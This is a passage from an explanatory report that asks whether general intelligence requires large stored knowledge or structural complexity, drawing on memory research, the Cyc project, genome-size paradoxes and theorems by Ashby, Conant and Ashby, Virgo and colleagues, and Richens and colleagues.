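A direct test did not support investment theory. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Fluid ability at the start did not significantly predict how much crystallized ability changed. Differences in learning have little time to build up in a year, so this is weak evidence against a theory about whole lifetimes. If Cattell was right, fluid and crystallized ability correlate because reasoning helps people gather knowledge, and the correlation gives no reason to think that more knowledge would improve anyone's reasoning.

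### Large memories

People with exceptional memories offer a more direct way to test whether holding more data brings more general ability. The best-known case is Kim Peek, an American who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*. Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen wrote in *Inside the Mind of a Savant* (2005) that Peek had learned some 9,000 books by heart. His overall IQ was 87, with some parts of the test in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability. He had trouble with figurative language. Once, when his father told him to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair so that his voice box was lower. Peek remembered all this text without a corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that normally joins the brain's two halves. One man with a very unusual brain can't establish a general rule, but his case shows that a huge memory need not come with equally strong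 reasoning.

People with *highly superior autobiographical memory* (HSAM) make a better comparison, because most of them live ordinary lives and don't use memory tricks. Given a date from decades ago, they can say what day of the week it was and what they did. For *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (2012), LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues screened 115 adults who claimed this ability. Thirty-one passed two telephone quizzes, one of which gave ten random dates and asked for the day of the week, a public event from around that time and a personal experience. Eleven came to the laboratory.

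| Correct answers | Eleven people with HSAM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 97% | 14.6% |
| Public event | 87% | 1.5% |
| Personal experience | 71% | 8.5% |

The comparison group did no better than chance (one in seven, or 14.3%) on the day of the week.

Their advantage was smaller in laboratory tests. The eleven were about as good as other people at repeating strings of digits, redrawing abstract designs and remembering pairs of words, but better at matching names to faces, recalling the details of a picture and retelling a story. So even their memory was exceptional mainly for their own lives and for dates.

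LePort and colleagues gave no IQ or reasoning test, so their study alone can't show whether a large memory comes with general ability. A 2024 systematic review, *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, covered twenty studies and found that intelligence was generally in the normal range, although one man was in the 90th percentile. The first person studied with this kind of memory had difficulty with a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The studies are small and, according to the review, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. But an effect on reasoning nearly as large as the effect on memory for dates would have been hard to miss, even with eleven people.

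Animal experiments can measure how much a memory holds. Fagot and Cook (2006), in *Evidence for large long-term memory capacities in baboons and pigeons*, showed pigeons and baboons thousands of pictures, one at a time. Each picture appeared on a screen with two coloured choices, according to Live Science's *Bird Brains Actually Brilliant*. The experimenters had picked the correct choice for each picture at random and kept it fixed. No rule connected the pictures with the answers, so the animals had to memorise every pair. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a random list of 5,000 two-way answers has no description much shorter than 5,000 bits, so being cleverer would not have reduced how much the animals had to store.

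With two choices, an animal that remembers nothing will still be right half the time. If it has memorised M of N pictures and guesses at the rest, its accuracy a is

a = M/N + ½ · (1 − M/N), so M = N · (2a − 1)

An animal that scores 75% on 1,600 pictures has memorised about 800 of them. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) had earlier trained two pigeons for more than 700 sessions. The birds reached 73% and 76% accuracy and retained about 830 pictures. In the 2006 experiment, pigeons reached a limit at 800 to 1,200 pictures. Baboons learned at least 3,500 to 5,000 and were still learning more when the experiment ended after more than three years.

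Pigeons can memorize a thousand pictures, which shows how much a small brain can store, but these experiments didn't measure general ability, and pigeons can do more than memorize pictures. Cook and Fagot (2009), in *First trial rewards promote 1-trial learning and prolonged memory*, found that pigeons and baboons can learn hundreds of pairs after a single exposure to each. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that learned the order of a list of items. They seemed not to understand the order of the middle items until the experimenters stopped presenting the test in an unfamiliar way. The human cases are therefore better evidence that memory can be strong where reasoning is weak, or the reverse.

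### Lenat, Feigenbaum and Cyc

In all these cases the brain could already reason to some degree. Some researchers in artificial intelligence instead tried to get intelligence by supplying knowledge. In the 1950s and 1960s many others had looked for a general reasoning procedure that would solve problems in any field, but the results were disappointing outside small puzzles. From the late 1960s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University promoted *expert systems*, programs that apply a large set of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One of them, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. Its reasoning procedure was simple, and its competence came from several hundred medical rules. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged 65% of its treatment plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% of the plans from each of five Stanford medical faculty members.

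Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat turned this experience into a general thesis in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Their "Knowledge Principle" holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. On this view, a better reasoning procedure adds comparatively little. If they were right, any competent system would need high information content, and Cattell's distinction would matter much less in practice.

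Expert systems had a weakness that Lenat and Feigenbaum called brittleness. A medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles, because its rules don't include the fact that cars aren't patients. Their remedy was to add more knowledge, specifically everyday facts that encyclopaedias leave out, such as that people can't be in two places at once and that a dead person stays dead. Lenat had started to collect these facts in 1984 with *Cyc*, a project in Austin, Texas, whose staff wrote them by hand in a logical language. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

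Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts the project's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, which is about 120 times the number of rules in the first estimate and nearly six times the labour. Cyc had paying users, including a hospital that used it to search patient records for clinical research. But it never became able to learn on its own by reading, and after forty years nobody considered it generally intelligent.

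Cyc held 30 million facts and had software to draw conclusions from them, but it still lacked general intelligence. This is evidence against the claim that stored knowledge is sufficient for general intelligence, but weaker evidence against the Knowledge Principle itself. A defender of the principle can say that Cyc had too few facts, or that much of what people know doesn't fit into logical sentences. MYCIN also still succeeded within its field. Knowing a great deal can substitute for reasoning well on a fixed and narrow task, which is one reason people so easily mistake one for the other.

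### One principle or many parts

Cyc's failure does not show what a system needs besides facts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of a great many small processes, or "agents", none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder activates three others, which choose a spot for the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The agent that adds blocks activates others to find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky thought human intelligence comes from the variety of such agents and the ways they manage one another, rather than from any single ingredient.

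On the report's measure of structural complexity, Minsky's theory requires a large N, many kinds of part and many links, so it supports the floor claim. It fits the increment claim less neatly, because it implies that a small addition to the system could produce a large gain in understanding. Papert's principle, which Minsky named after his colleague Seymour Papert, holds that some of the most important steps in a child's mental growth come from better ways of managing skills the child already has. Young children say that a tall, thin jar holds more water than a short, wide one, even after watching the same water poured from one to the other. Older children don't, and Minsky suggested that they have gained a few new managing agents that decide when to trust appearances.

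John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, reached a similar view from biology. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) claims that any program that makes a system intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. For example, a program for reading facial expressions relies on assumptions that are useless for predicting where a stone will land. He concludes that no master algorithm for general intelligence can exist, and that adding neurons or transistors won't produce one. Evolution instead bundled together many specialised programs, which Tooby calls "idiot savants", so that each could compensate for the weaknesses of others.

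If Tooby is right, each widening of intelligence needs another program. The system must also recognise which program suits the problem, settle conflicts between programs and translate their results into a common format. Tooby gives the example of being halfway up a cliff, where his fear of falling conflicted with the need to keep moving to reach safety. This is close to a mechanism for the increment claim, at least for gains in range. It explains less about gains in depth, such as getting better at mathematics without taking up a new subject.

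Tooby states the iron law without proving it, and the correlations between mental tests pose a problem for his view. If separate programs handled words, shapes and numbers, one might expect people who are good with words to be no better than average with shapes. The correlations don't refute his view, because general health or a gene that affects every nerve cell could improve all the programs at once. They also concern differences between people, whereas Tooby is describing the design that all people share.

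Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, argued the opposite. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he concluded from 70 years of AI research that search and learning, general methods that can use growing computing power, are by far the most effective in the end. Researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs that relied more on computation overtook those built on expert knowledge.

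Sutton's history is a little too simple. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched around 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using some 8,000 features built in by its designers, many based on chess knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that the networks used in computer vision also contain human insight, because their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks argued that people still supply knowledge, but at a different point.

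Sutton and Minsky disagree less than they appear to, because Sutton also considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex. For that reason, he wants researchers to stop writing those contents by hand and build only the methods that can discover them. The learning procedure can then be short even if the finished system is intricate. AlphaZero, for example, mastered three games with one simple procedure, but it trained a separate network for each, and the network that plays chess can't play Go. AlphaZero can therefore be described as one principle or as three specialists, depending on whether one means the procedure or the networks it produced.

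This also limits what Sutton's argument can show about description length. A short program can regenerate AlphaZero because all of its experience came from games against itself. But a system that learns from photographs or human speech takes in patterns from outside, so a program that reproduces the trained system may have to include much of that data.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, objected to judging machines by skill alone. Given enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, designers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score may reveal more about their budget than about the machine's ability to learn. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account prior knowledge, experience and how hard it is to generalise.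 For a single task, and leaving out the weights he attaches to different tasks and courses of training, the measure is

efficiency = G / (P + E)

P stands for *priors*, the information about the task's solution that the learner has from the start. E stands for *experience*, the relevant information that it receives during training. G is the difficulty of generalising, which Chollet defines with the help of Kolmogorov complexity:

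G = K(S | T) / K(S)

S is the shortest program that solves the task at the required level, T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and K(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. G is zero if T already solves the whole task, because there was nothing to generalise, and close to one if T is no help in producing S.

Suppose two learners face a new kind of puzzle. Learner A holds the answers to ten million older puzzles, and learner B holds no answers at all. On the older puzzles A gets everything right and easily beats B. Neither has seen the new kind, and each starts with general notions, such as counting and symmetry, that are worth five examples. A needs 5,000 examples to reach the required level, while B needs five. If G is the same for both, then

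A: G / (5 + 5,000) = G / 5,005

B: G / (5 + 5) = G / 10

B is about 500 times as efficient. Giving A another ten million answers to old puzzles would double its stored data without changing its result, because those answers contain nothing about the new task. The formula also counts hidden help from designers. If B's designers had secretly built in further information worth 5,000 examples, B's total would be 5,005 + 5, or 5,010, and its advantage would disappear.

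Counting examples is a simplification, since Chollet measures priors and experience by Kolmogorov complexity as well. The full measure is therefore impossible to calculate, because Kolmogorov complexity is. The result also depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Chollet's practical answer was ARC, a set of puzzles that each give only a few examples and assume only the basic notions of objects, number and space that most people acquire in early childhood.

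The definition separates a learner's ability from the data it holds, much as Cattell's did, and adds a way to compare learners that start with different knowledge. It leaves open how complex an efficient learner has to be. A learner's machinery lowers its score only where it already contains part of the solution, so a vast network and a very short program would get the same score if they learned equally well from the same priors and experience.

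## Genome size, cell types and the complexity of organisms, from 1951

If biologists could measure the complexity of a whole organism and compare it with the organism's intelligence, living things could help show how complex an efficient learner has to be. Around 1950, the amount of DNA in a cell looked like a promising measure. If cells carry the instructions for building a body, a more complex body should need more of them.

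In *The Desoxyribonucleic Acid Content of Animal Cells and Its Evolutionary Significance*, Mirsky and Ris (1951) summarised evidence that each set of chromosomes holds the same amount of DNA in every cell of an organism. A species therefore has a typical amount of DNA per set, which biologists call its C-value or genome size. They also found slight evidence that "higher" invertebrates have more DNA per cell than primitive ones.

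The pattern did not hold in wider comparisons. Palazzo and Gregory (2014) report in *The Case for Junk DNA* that the more than 200 salamander species measured so far all have between four and 35 times as much DNA as a human. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, C. A. Thomas named this mismatch between genome size and complexity the *C-value paradox* in 1971.

Genome size also differs between close relatives with similar bodies. Comparing them doesn't require a scale of complexity, which may be lacking for a salamander and a human. Onions and their nearest relatives vary more than fourfold in genome size, even excluding species with extra sets of chromosomes. *The C-Fern (Ceratopteris richardii) genome* reports about 965 million base pairs (the paired chemical units of DNA) for one wild rice and 390 million for cultivated rice.

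### Non-coding DNA

The discovery of non-coding DNA in the early 1970s resolved most of the paradox. Protein-coding genes occupy only about 2% of the human genome. Between half and two thirds of it consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places, though mutations have disabled most of them. The Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but roughly 100 times as much DNA, because it has accumulated transposable elements.

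Researchers still disagree about how much non-coding DNA is useful. ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the human genome, assigned a "biochemical function" to 80% of it. Palazzo and Gregory think this definition is far too loose. In what Gregory calls the onion test, they ask why an onion would need five times as much DNA as a human if most DNA is useful to the organism.

They also argue from mutations. A child has about 70 to 150 new mutations, of which statistical estimates suggest 2 to 10 are harmful. If mutations fall evenly across the genome and nearly all those in useful DNA do harm, then at most about 10% of the genome is useful. This estimate covers only DNA whose exact sequence matters. Some of the rest could serve as structural padding, but then we would also have to explain why the onion has extra padding.

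Most of an organism's DNA is therefore a poor guide to its complexity. Why some species accumulate so much more DNA than others is a separate question, which many researchers now call the C-value enigma.

### Gene counts

Once biologists knew about non-coding DNA, many expected the number of genes to track complexity instead. The first complete genomes did not support this. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* (2010) gives about 25,000 genes for humans, 19,500 for a roundworm and 46,000 to 55,000 for rice. The human figure has since fallen to about 20,000, according to *The Primary Role of Noncoding RNA in the Pathogenesis of Cancer* (2025), which gives 19,700 for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with only about a thousand cells. Biologists call the failure of gene counts to track complexity the *G-value paradox*.

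| | Genome size, in base pairs | Genes | Genes per million base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.1 billion | about 20,000 | 6 |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 100 million | 19,700 | about 200 |
| Cultivated rice | 390 million | 46,000–55,000 (early estimate) | 118–141 |
| South American lungfish | 91 billion | about 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Fork fern (*Tmesipteris oblanceolata*) | 160.45 billion | not counted | unknown |

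The lungfish has the largest animal genome sequenced so far, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World's Largest Animal Genome Belongs to an Odd, Air-Breathing Fish*. Its gene count comes from a 2026 post by the journal *Science*, which the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg quotes in *Риба с 30 пъти повече ДНК от хората постави нов животински рекорд*. The marbled lungfish probably has even more DNA, around 133 billion base pairs, but nobody has sequenced its genome yet, according to Discover Magazine's *The Largest Animal Genome Belongs to a Freshwater Fish*.

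The fern, from New Caledonia, has the largest known genome of any organism. Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024), in *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*, stained its cell nuclei with a fluorescent dye and compared their glow with that of nuclei from a plant of known genome size. This method measures the amount of DNA without reading it, so it can't show how many genes the fern has.

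The usual response to the G-value paradox is that some species use their genes in more ways. A cell can cut up the copy of a gene and join the pieces in different combinations to make several proteins from one gene. Other stretches of DNA control when and where each gene is active. Both mechanisms exist and could explain how a human and a worm get such different bodies from similar numbers of genes. But this response risks repeating what happened with brain size, when scientists kept adjusting the measure until humans came first.

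The table needs no such correction when the question is about intelligence. Rice has more genes than a human and no nervous system, so having many genes isn't sufficient for intelligence. If complexity means the number of genes, the comparison between human and worm counts against the increment claim, because humans are vastly more intelligent than the worm but have barely more genes.

### Cell types

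An organism's body may be a better guide to its complexity than its DNA. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, uses *descriptive complexity*, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated it by saying that a book about a crab would be longer than an equally detailed book about a millipede, whose segments are mostly alike. Because this measure, like Kolmogorov's, is highest for disordered things, Miconi also defines *functional complexity*, which applies descriptive complexity only to systems whose parts interact to produce a particular result.

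Both quantities are hard to measure in a real animal, so biologists often count cell types instead. In structural complexity, this count is k, the number of kinds of part. It depends on how finely the cells are sorted. In 2023, Siletti and colleagues mapped the adult human brain and sorted its cells into 461 clusters, or 3,313 on a finer division.

Miconi cites some evidence that the largest number of cell types in any animal has risen over time, but this could have happened without evolution favouring complexity. Suppose that 1,024 lineages start at the lowest level of complexity. At each of ten steps, every lineage has an even chance of rising or falling one level, except that a lineage at the bottom stays there instead of falling. On average, one lineage will rise at all ten steps. The maximum goes up by about ten levels, even though no step favoured complexity, because the lineages had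 room to spread in only one direction. Biologists call this a *passive trend*, as opposed to a *driven* one, in which a bias towards higher values operates throughout. Miconi concludes that a passive trend best explains the growth of complexity in evolution.

Many lineages have become simpler. Darwin pointed out that natural selection can remove organs a creature no longer needs, and asked what an intestinal worm would gain from being highly organised. *Encephalitozoon intestinalis*, a single-celled parasite, has lost genes as well as non-coding DNA, and its genome of 2.6 million base pairs is the smallest known of any organism whose cells have a nucleus. Over the last 100 million years, the South American lungfish's fins shrank to thin filaments even as its genome grew by the equivalent of a whole human genome every 10 million years.

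Few studies have tested whether animals with more cell types are more intelligent. The most complex and the most intelligent animals both appeared late in the history of life, but this is weak evidence of a link, because two quantities that start near their minimum and spread out at random will both have rising maximums even if neither affects the other. A count of cell types for the whole body includes those in the gut, skin and liver, which have little to do with thinking. A count within the brain would be more relevant, provided that researchers classified cells in equal detail for every species.

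### Tadpoles with an extra set of chromosomes

Genome size can still affect a nervous system indirectly, because cells with more DNA tend to be larger. More DNA may even lead to a simpler brain. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that amphibians with larger nerve cells tend to have simpler brains, and that birds with larger genomes tend to have smaller brains relative to their bodies.

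Species differ in many ways besides genome size, so Liu and colleagues changed genome size within one species, the African clawed frog. They put half of each batch of newly fertilised eggs in an ice bath for 15 minutes. The cold stopped the eggs from discarding a spare set of the mother's chromosomes. The resulting tadpoles had three sets instead of two, or 54 chromosomes instead of 36, and grew into normal-looking frogs.

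Their neurons had about one and a half times the usual volume. The fibres that carry a neuron's signals were nearly twice as long in total, but they didn't branch more. The brain was only slightly larger, because it contained about a third fewer cells. Gene activity was much the same as in ordinary tadpoles, but a chemical marker of neural activity was higher in all three main brain regions.

The tadpoles with extra chromosomes also behaved differently. Just after a vibration, they swam faster than their siblings, but they then cruised more slowly and were more likely to stop. Earlier studies had found that salamanders with extra chromosome sets did worse at learning water mazes. Liu and colleagues looked for a similar effect by repeating the vibration seven times, but neither group changed its swimming speed, so they could not compare learning. The single-neuron measurements come from a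 small sample, 26 forebrain cells in ordinary tadpoles and 17 in the others.

The extra chromosomes raised the amount of stored data by half but added little new information, because they were further versions of chromosomes the tadpoles already had. The brain had fewer parts. The experiment shows that genome size, cell size and cell number don't always rise together, and that a change in genome size can alter behaviour by changing the size and number of cells. It doesn't show whether the tadpoles became more or less intelligent.

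### How much wiring can a genome specify?

The size of the genome also limits how much detail about a brain an animal can inherit through its DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the figure that Refractor gives. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, so it carries at most two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and very roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Suppose that one wanted to list those connections neuron by neuron. Each entry would have to name the neuron at the other end, and picking one out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits:

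10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes

The list of connections is about 580,000 times too long for the genome. A code that ignored the order of each neuron's connections would be a little shorter, but it would still need about 28 bits per connection. Even if the genome contained nothing else, it would have room for only one bit per 16,000 connections. If Palazzo and Gregory are right that at most 10% of human DNA is functional, that leaves less than 80 megabytes, which has to cover the rest of the body too.

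Unlike a human, the roundworm *C. elegans* could in principle inherit its wiring as a list of connections. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes a little over eight bits, so the whole list would take about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human brain has more than ten billion times as many connections as the worm's, but the human genome is only about 30 times as large.

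This arithmetic applies only to a list of connections. Wiring that follows a pattern can have a much shorter description, just as a long string of ones can. The genome must therefore supply rules for growth and learning that specify, for example, which kinds of cell to make, where their fibres should go and how activity should strengthen or weaken a connection. Those rules, together with chance and experience, produce the individual connections.

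### Nielsen and the search for a simple algorithm

If rules that fit in a genome can produce an intelligent brain, perhaps the principles of intelligence are fairly simple. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a textbook on neural networks, considers this possibility in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* (LibreTexts). He starts from the roughly 125 million base pairs at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ, which amount to 250 million bits at two bits each. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so he assumes half, or 125 million bits. That is equivalent to some 25 million words of English text, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. He thinks a group of people could understand that much together.

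Nielsen compares this with a description of the adult brain that uses ten numbers for each connection and takes about 70 quadrillion (7 × 10¹⁶) bits, making it about half a billion times longer than the genetic description. But the genetic description covers only the difference between two species' brains, not an entire brain. Even compared with the whole human genome, the brain description is about 11 million times longer. That gap is enormous, and Nielsen's conclusion that genes specify only the brain's broad architecture and principles still holds.

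His estimate of 125 million bits may also be much too high. If only a tenth of human DNA is functional, and the differences between the species are spread evenly, the functional differences come to about 25 million bits for the whole body.

Two genomes can also differ in many places and still be the same length. Humans could have become more intelligent than chimpanzees through genetic changes that left the genome's total length almost the same. If complexity means the length of the genome, then Nielsen's figure doesn't support the increment claim.

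The best evidence he gives for a simple algorithm is an experiment on ferrets, published in 2000. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Groups of cells tuned to particular orientations, typical of the visual cortex, began to form there. The resulting map was less orderly than usual, but the ferrets could learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn by similar rules. But the tests covered only crude vision, and a shared rule for processing the senses falls far short of an algorithm for general intelligence.

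Nielsen also considers evidence against a simple algorithm, including behaviours found in every human culture, such as music and the use of pronouns, and the hundreds of brain regions with different structures that Minsky cited in support of his theory of many agents. He replies that different regions could arise from common principles, much as gravity explains the motions of planets, comets and stars. That is possible, but the analogy is not evidence that the brain works this way. Nielsen says the question is open, and he favours a simple algorithm mainly because optimists are more likely to try new things. This is a reason to look for such an algorithm, but it doesn't make one more likely to exist.

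### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, drew a different conclusion from the same arithmetic. In 2019 he argued that animals rely heavily on abilities they don't have to learn, such as a colt's ability to walk within hours of birth. Animals must inherit these abilities through the genome, whose capacity is small compared with the wiring of the brain. Zador called this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. Because of it, the genome can specify only wiring that follows compact rules.

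Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each unit in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, calculated the strength of the connection between two units from their labels. They trained the small network to reproduce the connections of large networks that had already learned a task, then used it to generate new large networks.

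The small network could be several orders of magnitude shorter than the list of connections. Even so, before any training of their own, the networks it generated could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On the more complex problems, they were also better at learning new tasks. The large network kept all its parts and connections while its description shrank. The tasks were narrow ones such as recognising images, so the results show that a bottleneck can preserve a skill, but not how short a description of general intelligence could be.

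### Cells, chance and experience

One objection to all these calculations is that DNA cannot build an organism by itself. It needs an egg cell with working machinery to read it and, in mammals, a womb. A lizard's DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the genome is a program for one particular machine, and a full description of a human would have to include that machine.

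The objection is sound for the total, but it is weaker for comparisons between related species. Human and chimpanzee eggs work in much the same way, so the machinery adds a similar amount to both descriptions. The chemistry of development also cannot add unlimited design. With the same egg and the same surroundings, and leaving chance aside, n bits of DNA can lead to at most 2ⁿ different outcomes, however complicated the steps in between. If a useful feature of the brain depends on inherited choices, those choices must be in the DNA or the egg.

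Chance in development adds detail to the brain. Identical twins start with virtually the same DNA, yet their neurons don't make exactly the same connections. These chance differences lengthen a full list of one twin's connections, but they don't necessarily make the twin more able.

Experience is the more important source because it can add useful information. A child doesn't inherit the words of a language or the layout of a town, and has to store both in the brain. An adult brain may therefore hold far more than 775 megabytes. The genome's capacity limits how much of the brain's design can come from DNA, but not how much a person can learn.

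## Theorems on how complex a capable agent must be, 1956 to 2025

Animals and genomes show only how intelligence happened to evolve on Earth. An argument that greater intelligence requires greater complexity would have to cover every possible system, including ones nobody has built. Since the 1950s, several researchers have tried to prove theorems that general. The first concerned control, a more limited ability than general intelligence. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature by keeping it steady.

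### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, set out the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He explained it as a game in which one player picks a disturbance and the other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome of each pair, and the regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. In one of Ashby's examples, which *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces, the regulator can always win because it can respond to every disturbance in a way that produces the same outcome.

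Other tables are less favourable. The one below has eight disturbances and two responses, and with either response, no two disturbances lead to the same outcome.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome of response B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

The regulator's best plan is to play A against disturbances 1 to 4 and B against the rest, which leaves the outcomes a, b, c and d. No plan can leave fewer than four outcomes, because the regulator has only two responses and must use one of them against at least four of the eight disturbances, which lead to at least four different outcomes.

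In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called the logarithm of such a number its *variety*, so division becomes subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 3 bits − 1 bit = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The law assumes that no single response sends two disturbances to the same outcome. Thick walls violate this assumption because they turn many outdoor temperatures into nearly the same indoor temperature before the thermostat acts. *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore gives a version that also subtracts a constant for such buffering.

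Variety is a count of different responses, which is not the same as complexity. A regulator that must cancel any push from 1 to 1,000,000 units needs a million different responses, or about 20 bits of variety, but one short rule, "push back equally hard", produces all of them. Ashby's law therefore sets a minimum on the number of states a regulator must be able to take, but barely limits how short its description can be. The "Law of Requisite Complexity", used in the 2025 philosophy paper to defend the floor claim, replaces variety with complexity, and Ashby's counting argument does not prove that version.

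### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later worked with the engineer Roger Conant on a bolder claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), they hoped to show that anyone who controls a system has to build a model of it, whether they mean to or not. If so, a brain that keeps its owner alive must contain a model of its surroundings, and a complicated world would seem to require a complicated brain.

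They had in mind regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it does harm. For example, when ice-cold air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body makes more heat, so the temperature in the cow's brain rises without falling first.

In Conant and Ashby's mathematical version, an event in the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose a successful regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes more predictable and lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was successful. Every response it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can keep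 just one response for each event without changing the outcomes. This gives a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event, and they called this rule a model of the system.

That is much less than most people mean by a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule could assign the same response to every event and so hold no information about the system. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a broken heater that always leaves a room at freezing point has zero outcome entropy. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he had seen in mathematics.

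Conant and Ashby admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex. So their theorem shows that the simplest successful regulators are what they call "models", not that a successful regulator must be complex.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator but uses a different notion of model. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of certain states. They proved that, for any good regulator, an observer can assign these beliefs so that they change consistently with what the agent senses and the agent always "believes" that its goal is met.

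The theorem by Virgo and colleagues applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can assign it only one, unchanging belief. A detective who rules out suspects one by one also satisfies the theorem, but has beliefs that depend on the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial and say the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Since a doorstop is a good regulator in their sense, good regulation by itself sets no useful minimum on complexity.

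### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent needs to reach many different goals in the same environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it.

People use the term *world model* loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly, as a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

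Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions to choose from and follows a fixed rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its allowed failure rate.

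The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Imagine a button that opens a door with unknown probability P. The experimenter tells the agent to press it n times, and to aim for one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A perfect agent pursues whichever result is more likely. When r is low it goes for "more than r", and when r is high it goes for "at most r". It switches near the median number of openings, which is close to P × n. With 100 presses and a switch at 30, P must be about 0.3. Repeating this for each combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only within limits, and the error in the estimate is at most

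√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07 when n is 100 and 0.007 when n is 10,000. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the maximum error at n = 100 is almost five times P, so a capable agent need not know whether the event ever happens.

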